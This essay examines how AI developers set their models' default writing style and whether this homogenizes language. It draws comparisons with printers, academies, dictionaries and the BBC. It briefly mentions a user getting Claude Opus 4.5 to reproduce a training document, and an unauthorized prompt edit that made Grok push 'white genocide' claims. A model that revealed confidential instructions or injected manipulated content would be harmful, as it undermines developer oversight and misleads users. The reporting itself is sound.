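# Who decides how AI models write, and what their style does to linguistic diversity

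## What a model's voice is and what linguistic diversity means

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word (a "token") comes next. A few companies build the models most people use: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). People use these models to draft emails, essays, reports and job applications, and the drafts tend to have a recognisable style. The companies choose some of that style deliberately, and some is a by-product of training. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists now study how the variety of human writing changes when many people draft with the same few models.

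### Voice, character and default

A model's voice is the recurring choices of words, syntax, tone and format that make its text recognisable. Suppose a tenant asks a model to write a short message telling the landlord that the boiler has stopped and someone needs to come by Friday. The model could return any of these messages.

> Hi Dana! Hope your week's going well. Just a quick heads-up that the boiler has stopped working. Would it be possible for someone to take a look by Friday? Thank you so much!

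> Dana, the boiler's dead. Can you get someone here by Friday?

> Dear Dana, I am writing to report that the boiler has stopped working. I would be grateful if an engineer could attend by Friday.

The facts and the request stay the same each time, but the greeting, the contractions, the punctuation and the amount of softening language around the request change.

These differences are large enough to measure. Rudnicka (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six current models the same prompts on societal topics and found that contractions ranged from about 1,200 per million words in one model to more than 30,000 in another. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models from 2024 had written a given text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each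 answer barely reduced its accuracy, so much of a model's voice is in its word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the answers, so what a model includes in its answers is recognisable too.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes the styles of current models, based on the explanations that AI detectors gave for their guesses. GPT models hedge, flag gaps instead of inventing specifics, and often use aphorisms. Claude models write with dry wit and end quietly. Gemini models stack adjectives and intensifiers. GPT also omits the Oxford comma, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. The detectors are themselves language models, so a human reader might pick out other traits. Two of the three detectors also tended to cite different traits for Claude.

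A model's voice is the part of its character that comes through in its writing. Character here means stable dispositions, such as warmth, candour or deference. The first boiler message sounds eager to please and the second sounds blunt, though neither mentions an attitude. Dispositions can affect which words a model uses. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, even-handedness on political subjects includes using neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where possible.

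A default is how a model writes when nobody has asked for a particular style. The tenant who types only "boiler broke, need someone by Friday, write to landlord" gets the default, whichever of the three messages that is. Every model has a default, because it has to write the message somehow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's document, sorts defaults by how easily they can be overridden. Some require an explicit instruction. Others, called guidelines, can be overridden by context. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. OpenAI prefers to make as many instructions as possible guidelines, to avoid being paternalistic. It describes its default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", which is closer to the first boiler message than to the other two.

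### Where a voice comes from

Training changes the model itself, while instructions affect one conversation at a time. The numbers below are for Olmo 3, a family of openly published models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed their training stage by stage. One version, Think, reasons at length before it answers, and another, Instruct, answers directly.

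1. Pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, some of it by now written with AI. For Olmo 3 this came to about 6 trillion tokens. The product is a base model, which continues a text and has no particular training in answering questions. It has habits already: Sun and colleagues' classifier told four base models apart 87.3% of the time, where chance is 25%.
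2. Supervised fine-tuning. The developer trains the model further on example answers, which it learns to imitate. Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million examples that two other models had produced. Whoever writes the examples, person or machine, can pass on a manner along with the content.
3. Preference data. Raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses the record of which they liked better to push the model towards answers of that kind. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 260,000 pairs of answers, and for some of them the judge was a GPT model. A taste for bullet points among the raters, if there is one, can enter here.
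4. Reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward signal), and training raises the number. The score may reflect raters' preferences, or a mechanical check such as whether a sum is right.
5. The system prompt. A developer who builds a product on the model places standing instructions before the user's conversation. A bank might ask for formal prose and no jokes.
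6. The user's instructions. These include requests such as "make it shorter". Some products also have a personality setting, a style preset that the user can select in place of the default.

A model's voice can remain recognizable even when a user tells it how to write. When Sun and colleagues told four models to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Forbidding lists, bold type and other formatting brought it to 91.4%. The models followed the instructions, but these concerned only length and layout, so the test doesn't show how much a user could change a model's voice by asking for a different one.

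The training stages can also narrow the range of what one model writes. Karouzos and colleagues had small Olmo 3 models (seven billion parameters) answer each prompt 16 times and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the Think version, fine-tuning on examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. In the Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix, fine-tuning removed 38% and the preference stage another 23%. Think ended up with 38% of the original variety and Instruct with 34%. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. So training a model to score well probably doesn't have to narrow its range, at least at this size, and the choice of examples and preferences matters a great deal.

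### Languages, varieties and individual writers

All of that concerns variety among one model's answers. The linguistic diversity that matters for human writing is variation in linguistic form between writers or groups. People use the phrase for different things that need to be distinguished.

Linguistic diversity includes the differences between languages, such as Welsh, Quechua and English, and the world loses some of this diversity when a language loses its last speakers. It also includes the differences between varieties of one language. Indian English, Scottish English and African American English each have their own vocabulary and grammar. Individuals differ too. Two sisters who grew up in the same house may write quite differently, one in long, looping sentences and the other in fragments. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati,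 Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) similarly separates differences between languages from differences between groups and individuals within a language.

Diversity among languages and diversity within a language can move in opposite directions. A company that teaches its model to write good Welsh makes Welsh easier to use at work, which helps Welsh survive beside English. But if everyone who drafts in Welsh with the model gets the same polished Welsh, regional and personal differences among Welsh writers shrink. The dispute over default style is mainly about differences between varieties of a language and between individual writers, which a default can reduce even if nobody switches languages.

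This variation carries information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues point out that extroverts use more words about people and family when they write about their past, and that people at risk of Alzheimer's disease show early signs in their writing, such as repetition and missing function words. They also acknowledge that variation can make coordination harder, and that a common standard can protect writers from readers who are prejudiced against their dialect. Losing diversity therefore doesn't necessarily harm everyone.

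Homogenization is a fall in the variation between texts by different writers, so detecting it requires comparing several texts. The term "lexical diversity" causes much confusion because researchers often use it for the number of different words within a single text. Each essay in a collection can have a rich vocabulary even if all the essays use almost the same words.

### Form and ideas

Texts can also be alike in content or in form. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing as places where essays may converge. Only phrasing is clearly a matter of linguistic form. The boiler messages have the same content in different forms, whereas a set of opinion columns could reach opposite conclusions in the same cadence.

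Variety in wording and variety in content do not always change together. When the Olmo 3 Think model wrote stories, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the model was telling much the same story in many phrasings. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and others analysed 880,000 texts and found the opposite pattern, in which the core content survived while the writing became more uniform and less complex. The most likely reason for the difference is the task. A model polishing a finished draft works with ideas a person has already supplied, whereas a model writing from a one-line prompt has to supply its own.

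Form also has parts, such as vocabulary and sentence structure, and their variety can change in opposite directions. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which instruction tuning, the training that teaches a base model to follow requests, made vocabulary more varied and sentence structure less varied. Counting distinct words would have shown only the change in vocabulary.

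### How better texts can add up to less variety

In a hypothetical example, four colleagues write sentences that average 8, 14, 22 and 32 words. Readers like an average of 18 words best, so they give it ten points and take off half a point for every word above or below it. All four colleagues use the same assistant, which writes 18-word sentences by default and moves each writer's average halfway to 18.

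| Writer | Words per sentence, alone | Rating, alone | Words per sentence, with the assistant | Rating, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 14 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Chidi | 22 | 8 | 20 | 9 |
| Dora | 32 | 3 | 25 | 6.5 |

Every rating goes up, and the average rises from 6 to 8, but the average gap between two writers halves, from 13.3 words to 6.7. A reader who scores one text at a time sees only the improvement. Each writer has a good reason to use the assistant, and none of them can restore the lost variety alone. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes the same tension, in which shared assistance makes each writer easier to read but reduces linguistic diversity across the population.

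The arithmetic depends on readers agreeing with one another and with the assistant. If half of them preferred eight-word sentences, accepting the assistant's help would make Ana's writing less appealing to that half.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes experimental work by Doshi and Hauser, who found that access to a model's ideas improved writers' individual stories but made them more similar to one another. The Olmo 3 stories show the same pattern with no human writer involved. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, yet 16 stories from a trained model amounted to about 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model.

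### How many people share a default

If four colleagues write with the same assistant, their shared style is only an office habit, but the most popular assistants are used on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The two figures can't be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both products. Not every user writes with these models, although *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) gives writing, editing and generating ideas as their most common use. If one in a hundred of OpenAI's weekly users sent a single message drafted in the default style,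 that would be 12 million such messages a week.

Use is concentrated in a few AI assistants, though less than it was. According to estimates by the measurement firm Comscore, cited by Rijo, ChatGPT's share of prompts among seven assistants in the United States fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The choice of models within one product can be even narrower. Since 9 October, people with free Gemini accounts have had access to one model, Flash-Lite, down from three.

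Competition between companies adds variety only if their models sound different. The three detectors in *Frontier models need only one text* found Claude's dry wit in two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. They found Claude's traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. Two of the detectors also found several of GPT's traits in Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max.

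## How earlier language standards were chosen and spread

Printers, academies, dictionary makers and broadcasters gave large populations a shared way of writing or speaking long before AI companies did. Only some of them intended to, and their success varied widely.

### Four steps and an ideology

In standardization, people select one variety of a language, write down its rules, spread it and come to accept it. The linguist Einar Haugen divided this process into four steps in *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966).

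1. Selection. Someone picks the variety that will serve as the model. The people who already speak it gain prestige and, in Haugen's words, "a headstart in the race for power and position".
2. Codification. Scholars or officials fix its form in spelling rules, grammars and dictionaries. The ideal is minimal variation in form, with one spelling and one pronunciation for every word.
3. Elaboration. Writers extend it to new uses, such as law, physics and government. The ideal is maximal variation in function.
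4. Acceptance. People take it up, usually because they get something in return for the effort of learning it, such as a government post or membership in a nation. Even a small group of users can keep a standard alive if they are influential.

Haugen mostly meant deliberate planning from above. Joseph, Rutten and Vosters (2020), in *Dialect, language, nation*, contrast this "engineered" standardization with a "circumstantial" kind, in which a variety becomes the usual one for a purpose such as legal or religious prose and then becomes the standard without anyone intending it.

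In *Authority in Language* (1985), James and Lesley Milroy added people's attitudes to the account, tracing standardization to "intolerance of optional variability in language". Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. James Milroy's *The Ideology of the Standard Language* (2007) compares a standard language to a standard electrical plug. English speakers use both "you were" and "you was", and uniformity only requires them to settle on either one. But people who grow up with a standard come to think that "I seen it" breaks a rule of the language itself, and if pressed they explain that "seen" is a participle. Milroy regards this explanation as a rationalization, because "I seen it" would be correct if the standard had happened to include it.

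Haugen and Milroy disagree about whose variety of a language becomes the standard. Haugen thought that an established elite's speech would almost inevitably prevail. Milroy objected that the upper classes of Boston and New York had no effect on the accent of American network broadcasting, and that standards mostly come from people who earn their living by communicating widely, such as lawyers, journalists and business people. France fits Haugen's view better, and English printing fits Milroy's.

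### Caxton and the printers

William Caxton, a merchant, set up England's first printing press at Westminster in 1476. He had no official authority over English, but he had to choose spellings and words for books he wanted to sell in more than one region. In the prologue to his *Eneydos* (1490), he tells of a London merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "egges". She answered that she spoke no French, and understood only when someone else asked for "eyren". Caxton wondered which word to write. "Eggs" eventually replaced "eyren".

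Early printers standardized written language more through circumstance than by planning. Joseph and colleagues note that shared writing norms had already emerged in late medieval England, so printers probably sped up a process that had begun without them. They also cite research that attributes the convergence of sixteenth-century German spelling more to technical changes in printing than to grammarians' advice.

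Print fixed spelling much more firmly than it fixed speech. The BBC's 1929 pamphlet on pronunciation, reproduced in Terra Media's *Broadcast English*, says English spelling reflects how people spoke in the century after printing arrived. Pronunciation has since changed, which is why "plough", "rough", "cough" and "dough" look as though they should rhyme. Lloyd James, a phonetician who advised the BBC, complained in 1938 that the English had left their language "too much in the hands of the printer".

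### The French academy and the campaign against patois

In France, the speech of the region around Paris became dominant as the crown grew stronger. *Linguistic politics during the French Revolution* describes how Norman, Picard, Provençal and other regional varieties sank to the status of "patois", which Haugen explains as a dialect that people no longer write for literary or official purposes. Cardinal Richelieu later founded the Académie française, in 1635, to give the language rules, and its members published their first dictionary in 1694. According to Milroy, the most visible activity of such academies is condemning new words, especially ones borrowed from other languages.

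Haugen considered French probably the most highly standardized language in Europe, but most of the population did not speak it well. In June 1794 the priest and revolutionary politician Henri Grégoire, in *Rapport sur la nécessité et les moyens d'anéantir les patois* (Report on the Need and Means to Annihilate the Patois), estimated that at least six million French people did not know the national language and that as many more could barely hold a conversation in it. After more than 150 years, the academy's norm was used largely by people who read and wrote.

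The revolutionary parliament, the National Convention, had Grégoire's report printed and sent to every commune in France. The revolutionaries saw dialects as a relic of feudalism that kept citizens loyal to their region instead of the nation. They also argued on egalitarian grounds that people who could now hold any public office needed to know the language of government. But the report alone could not teach people French, and primary school became compulsory only in 1882. Joseph and colleagues consider schools and the printing press crucial to the spread of standard languages in Europe. In Haugen's time, the French state still refused to count Breton speakers in its census.

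### Johnson, Webster and the measured effect of a norm

Jonathan Swift wanted a similar authority in England, and in 1712 he called for some method of "fixing our language for ever". The English rejected the idea of an academy, largely because they associated it with what Haugen calls French "tyranny". Instead, a group of London booksellers hired Samuel Johnson to write a dictionary, which appeared in 1755. Johnson wrote in his preface that no lexicographer could keep a language from changing. Milroy notes that he sometimes accepted two spellings of a word, such as "soap" and "sope" or "choke" and "choak". His authority rested on his reputation and on people buying the book.

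In the United States, Noah Webster published his first dictionary in 1806 and his *American Dictionary of the English Language* in 1828. Spellings such as "color" and "center" became marks of American English. Webster's successors marketed their dictionaries as authoritative. *Standard Language Myth* (2019) notes that the 1993 edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary carried the slogan "The Voice of Authority".

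Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, measured how quickly such norms took hold, using about five million digitized texts from 1800 to 2008. They compared spellings that the Spanish academy had changed by official reform, American spellings that dictionaries had promoted, and changes that nobody had directed. They then fitted a simple model. Each year a fraction *c* of writers stubbornly use one form. Of the rest, a fraction *γ* follow the authority, and the others copy whatever is in use, in proportion to how common it is. If the stubborn writers prefer the old form, the new form's share of uses *n* changes like this:

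*n*(next year) = (1 − *c*)(1 − *γ*) × *n*(this year) + (1 − *c*) × *γ*

The last column of the table comes from putting the fitted values into the model. The times are approximate because the published values are rounded.

| Who promoted the new form | Example | Fitted *γ* | Years to go from half of uses to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Spanish academy | *quando* to *cuando* | 0.2 | 4 to 5 |
| American dictionaries and reformers | "centre" to "center" | 0.02 | about 70 |
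| No authority | "rubbish" to "garbage" (in American books) | almost 0 | about 460 |

In the last case the stubborn writers prefer the new form, and they alone drive the change.

A tenfold difference in *γ* is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dictionaries. The *Chicago Tribune* adopted reformed spellings in 1883, for instance, and the model cannot separate the newspaper's influence from Webster's. Americans also preferred "behavior" to "behaviour" almost a century before they preferred "behaviors" to "behaviours", which is odd if they were simply following a dictionary. Publishers and copy editors also influence spelling in books, so a sudden change in print doesn't mean people changed how they spelled in their own letters.

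Amato and colleagues also studied only changes that had happened, so they left out failed attempts. President Theodore Roosevelt ordered simplified spellings for official documents in 1906, but "thru" never replaced "through" in ordinary American prose. Sometimes the authority follows public usage. The Spanish academy put the accented form *sólo* ("only") in its dictionary in 1956, long after writers had begun using it.

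### The BBC chooses a voice for its announcers

The BBC is the closest precedent for a company choosing how its own product sounds. In 1926, after many complaints from listeners, described in the newspaper report *Radio and Pronunciation*, it appointed an Advisory Committee on Spoken English. Robert Bridges, the Poet Laureate, chaired it, and its members included the phonetician Daniel Jones and the playwright George Bernard Shaw. The committee ruled on "doubtful words", which educated speakers pronounced in more than one way.

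John Reith, who ran the BBC, wrote in a 1929 pamphlet that there had been "no attempt to establish a uniform spoken language" and that the aim was "a common denominator of educated speech" for announcers. But Schwyter (2015), in *The early BBC on the vexed question of pronunciation*, concludes that the BBC's pronunciation committee also saw itself as a model for listeners and an active standardizer. Its rulings bound only the announcers, but the BBC published them in its magazine, the *Radio Times*, and in very popular pamphlets. The rulings were contentious from the beginning. Five outside readers reviewed an early list of 322 pronunciations and objected to 99.

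The committee had trouble getting even the BBC's own staff to follow its rules, which were based more on spelling than on speech. It wanted announcers to sound the "r" after vowels, to keep "which" distinct from "witch", and to give unstressed vowels their full value. In 1930 it replaced "gahrage" with "gerredge" and began publishing all its decisions as provisional. In 1934 it conceded that southern announcers could not pronounce "r" the northern way. The BBC stopped choosing between rival pronunciations by majority vote in 1937, and it suspended the committee when war broke out in 1939. It also closed a related group that had begun inventing words for general use. According to *BBC subcommittee on words goes rogue and has to be shut down*, the chairman of the BBC's governors refused "responsibility for modifying the English vocabulary".

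The committee did much better with names. It published the pronunciations of some 1,500 English places, many of them supplied by listeners, and this work survives in a BBC database of more than 200,000 entries. These rulings were probably easier to follow because few people have a settled way of pronouncing the name of a village they have never heard of. Schwyter adds that the committee had a lasting effect on public ideas of correctness. It had much less effect on people's accents. Modern estimates put speakers of Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent most people associate with the early BBC, at only 3% to 5% of the population. Shaw had argued at the time that hardly anyone spoke that way or wanted to. The BBC now broadcasts many regional accents.

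### Whether broadcasting changes speech

Linguists have long accepted that people pick up words and catchphrases from broadcasts, but they disagree more about whether broadcasts also change pronunciation and grammar. The most detailed evidence comes from Glasgow. *Television can also be a factor in language change* (Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues, 2013) examined two features associated with London's Cockney dialect: saying "fink" for "think", and turning the "l" in "milk" into a vowel. Both were spreading quickly among working-class teenagers in Glasgow, many of whom watched *EastEnders*, a BBC soap opera set in London.

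The wider project recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults reading word lists and chatting with friends, and asked them about their social lives and television viewing. *Bridging the gap(s)* (Stuart-Smith, 2017) reports that the position of the sound in the word best predicted the new pronunciations, followed by participation in local social practices, such as Glasgow street style, and then by strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*. Contact with friends and relatives in England was more weakly linked to them, and liking London or its accent mattered little or not at all.

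These are correlations, and some are fragile. For a third feature, saying "smoove" for "smooth", the link with television vanished when the researchers removed one especially innovative speaker from the data. They found no link for any of the vowels they tested. The teenagers also found it very hard to imitate *EastEnders* characters when asked, yet they used more of the new consonants than the characters did, so they were probably not simply copying the programme. Stuart-Smith suggests that the sounds already conveyed toughness and street sense locally, and that the programme may have reinforced this. She told the University of Glasgow that the media's influence "is weaker than that of actual social interaction".

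The change that television may have accelerated also moved speech away from the standard. The BBC's committee had tried to spread educated speech, but sixty years later the best evidence that broadcasting influenced British pronunciation involved Cockney. Stuart-Smith also cites evidence that English dialects grew more diverse during the twentieth century, which is hard to explain if people adopt a standard accent by listening to it. The results do not rule out a stronger effect on vocabulary, which is easier to pick up than pronunciation.

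### What people gained and lost

A standard lets people understand each other over long distances. Milroy, though he criticizes the ideology, says a standard variety is understood far more widely than a local dialect, and he compares its usefulness to that of common weights and measures. A printer can sell one edition to a whole country, and a court can use one wording of a law. Someone from a poor region who learns the standard can apply for posts that were closed to their parents, which was the French revolutionaries' best argument for a standard.

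Language standards mainly disadvantage people who grew up speaking something else. They have to learn the standard before they can compete with people who learned it at home, and they may be blamed personally if they fail. Milroy quotes a school inspector who wrote in 1925 that pupils in London elementary schools "can make noises, but they cannot speak". Milroy argues that employers who would not openly reject an applicant for their class or ethnicity still feel free to reject them for their grammar, which often has the same effect. Some schools enforced the standard violently. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes a Nigerian who recalls that many pupils "were flogged for using vernacular in school".

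A country can have a standard language without most of these harms. It can print its laws in one variety without teaching children that their parents' speech is wrong. Countries have usually done both, because the schools that spread the standard also taught that it was correct.

### How AI models compare

*Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) reports the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that mass schooling in standard languages produced the large supply of fairly uniform text that makes language models possible. A model trained on that text inherits choices that printers and academies made centuries ago.

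Haugen's steps apply to models unevenly. Developers select a style when they choose example answers and preferences, but a model can also pick up habits nobody selected if other models wrote its examples. Company style documents codify part of the result, while the rest is in the model's parameters, where nobody can look it up as they would a spelling. Elaboration is almost immediate, since the same model drafts love letters and contracts. Acceptance is the hardest to judge, because people can use a model for a quick email without accepting its prose as correct. Some people may also have little choice. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that models work less well in minoritized varieties, which pushes speakers to switch to standard ones.

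The biggest difference is that a model writes the text itself, whereas earlier standards worked only through people who had learned them. Webster's readers had to remember "center", and the BBC's announcers had to change their pronunciation. In the terms of Amato and colleagues' model, each writer had to decide to follow the authority. Someone who sends an AI draft unchanged follows the default without learning it or perhaps even noticing it, which removes the step at which the BBC committee failed. But their own habits may stay the same, so a million similar emails could come from people who still speak, and write without AI, as differently as before.

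A model can also adapt to each user, whereas everyone who bought Johnson's dictionary got the same book. Platzgummer and colleagues link this to a broader trend towards mass customization of language online, and consider it an open question how models will affect variation within a language. Ugwuanyi takes up the linguist Christian Mair's idea of a "standardisation paradox", in which English becomes more uniform and more varied at the same time. How much variety survives will depend on whether users ask for it and whether the model can supply it. Mair found that ChatGPT often reverted to American English after he asked for British.

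The Spanish academy's reforms took years to reach most books, but an AI company can release a model with a new default style and change every user's drafts the next day. That makes a bad choice of style easier to reverse than a bad spelling rule. It could also keep any one style from becoming a lasting norm, because standards depend on stability, and a phrase that is widespread this year may be gone after two more releases.

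Most of the earlier authorities served a nation. Schneider (2020), in *Language and Publics in a Global Digital World*, describes national standards as products of nationalism and print, and asks what happens to them when communication crosses borders. AI companies mostly have commercial aims and customers in many countries. National bodies have begun to respond. Erdocia, Schneider and Migge (2025), in *Language in the age of AI technology*, examine how the Spanish academy is redefining its authority now that models produce so much text. The BBC's committee at least published its rulings in a magazine where listeners could dispute them, and it changed some in response. When someone in Lagos or Glasgow drafts with an American company's model, the default style comes from abroad, and no school, broadcaster or dictionary maker in either city has a formal say in it.

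## Who sets a model's voice

The company that trains a model has the most control over how it writes by default. It shares some of that control with contractors, users and the businesses that build products on the model.

| Who | What they can decide | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the company's behaviour document | The stated aim, such as how formal or warm the model should be | Whether training achieves it |
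| Staff who train the model's character and behaviour | The example answers, the reward signal and which version to release | Which accidental habits come along with the intended ones |
| Raters, and the staff who write their instructions | Which of two answers counts as better | Which answers come up for comparison |
| Writers of the system prompt | Standing instructions in one product | The habits the model learned in training |
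| Businesses that build on the model | Tone, persona and format for their own customers | The developer's fixed rules |
| Users | The style of their own conversations | What other people get by default |

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) counted tone, personality and response length as parts of model behaviour, so the Spec covered style from the beginning. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves each update. Staff usually aim to describe behaviour that the models already show or should show within about three months.

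Every instruction has a rank, and higher ranks override lower ones. OpenAI calls its own standing instructions "system messages" and those of a business "developer messages", though both serve as system prompts.

| Rank | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec only | Nobody |
| System | The Spec or OpenAI's system messages | OpenAI, through a system message |
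| Developer | A business's instructions, or defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; a business can also explicitly override the Spec's defaults |
| User | A user's requests, or defaults in the Spec | Businesses; users can also explicitly override the Spec's defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Businesses and users, explicitly or through context |

The October version (OpenAI, 2025) had detailed style rules, most of them guidelines. The model was to write clearly and directly, without purple prose, hyperbole or clichés, use bold type and bullet points judiciously, and sound like a colleague instead of a close friend. Under another guideline, it was to show warmth and gentle wit without "therapy speak", but a user who wrote curtly could switch off the warmth without meaning to. OpenAI ranked curiosity one step higher, as a user-level default, so users had to ask outright for less of it.

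OpenAI illustrated the rules with sample answers and labelled each one compliant or a violation. If a user types only "Hello.", the compliant reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and "Yo! What's up?" is a violation. If the user types "yooooooooo", the labels are reversed. In another example, a user asks for the gist of how encryption works. An accurate but dry answer is a violation, and so is one in which numbers perform an "intricate mathematical dance". The compliant answer begins "That's the clever part!"

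These examples can also pass on habits that the rules don't mention. OpenAI says it writes them partly to demonstrate the style it wants. In the sections on warmth and curiosity, all four compliant answers ask the user a question, and three contain dashes. The questions fit OpenAI's stated wish for a curious model, but the dashes may be a habit of the person or machine that drafted the examples.

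### Why OpenAI dropped most of its style rules

OpenAI has since retired most of this guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organized around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can ask for one side of an argument, but the model should not guess that the user wants it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports new guidance on using past chats and memories as context, which could help a model work out how a particular person likes to read.

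Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranks essentially unchanged. He objects to two of the deletions, "love humanity" and "be curious", which had been whole sections at user level. He thinks they are not matters of style and that OpenAI should have given them a higher rank. His objection depends on the difference between voice and character. A user's taste can reasonably settle how a model phrases things, but if curiosity is a disposition that affects which details and questions appear in the model's answers, removing it from the Spec changes more than the prose.

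In 2025, OpenAI said a model could in theory work out a suitable style from general principles, but it favoured detailed defaults because it thought relying on that would be impractical and make behaviour less predictable. By March 2026 it also argued that some written rules only made up for models' limited intelligence, and that models needed such rules less over time. In August, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it removed guidance written for models that predated reasoning, and dropping style rules fits the same trend.

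A more capable model still needs a default, though, because a request as short as the tenant's line about the boiler reveals little about the tenant's taste. Training now settles such cases with much less published guidance. OpenAI argued in March that intelligence can't resolve trade-offs between values, and that people need explicit rules to debate a model's behaviour. By that standard, the October version gives outsiders less to debate on style, even if the models become better at suiting each reader.

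### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were its lead authors, and Anthropic also credits several Claude models as contributors. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. Yuval Shany criticizes this choice in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He argues that if Anthropic thought the public would find the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to them.

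Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude's new constitution* that the document first came to light in late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. The text was not in the system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training. The version Anthropic later published runs to more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of Opus 4.5's published system prompt, so someone who read only the system prompt would have missed most of the written guidance on Claude's character.

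The constitution describes Claude's character more than its prose style. Anthropic hopes Claude will be curious, calm, warm, direct, open and courageous. Claude can adapt its tone to the setting and take on another voice or persona when a business or user legitimately asks for one. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose values and personality stay the same from part to part. Users can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and a business can restrict what its users may change.

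Anthropic also discusses the effects of one model talking to so many people. All copies of a model share the same parameters, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. In its guidance on pluralism, the company wants people from many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, and it wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also wants Claude to help people reason for themselves rather than depend on it too heavily.

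This passage comes closer to the concern about homogenization than OpenAI's 2025 style rules do, but it is mainly about values and ways of life. For example, it gives Claude a reason to respect a Nigerian user's views on family. The drafters left Claude to judge whether it should also keep that user's Nigerian English when it tidies an email.

Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance consistent with it. The constitution covers the general-access models, and some models Anthropic builds for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

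### What other companies publish

Developers around the world have begun to publish behaviour documents, with little independent guidance on how to write one, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). Constantin reports that Microsoft released its own in September 2026.

Some companies have disclosed their system prompts, the instructions they give a finished model. xAI began publishing those of its chatbot, Grok, in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The prompts don't show which answers xAI rewarded in training.

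Google and Meta had published less about style at that time. Google's 2025 guidelines for the Gemini app mostly listed harmful content to avoid. Meta kept its chatbot standards internal until Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of them in August 2025. Those pages covered what content was acceptable, including in conversations with children, but not the default prose style.

### From a document to a model

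A detailed document doesn't determine a model's voice on its own, because staff have to turn it into training. OpenAI can specify a colleague's tone in its Model Spec, but the people who choose the training examples and rewards have to produce it. The company uses different techniques for different aspects of behaviour, including personality, and gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version or teach something the company never intended. It can also produce the right answers for the wrong reasons, so that the model behaves differently in a new situation.

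Raters supply some of those rewards. OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors comparing the same answers agreed on which was better about 73% of the time, so roughly a quarter of these judgements depended on who was rating. OpenAI gave them written instructions on what to value when an answer was helpful in one way and worse in another.

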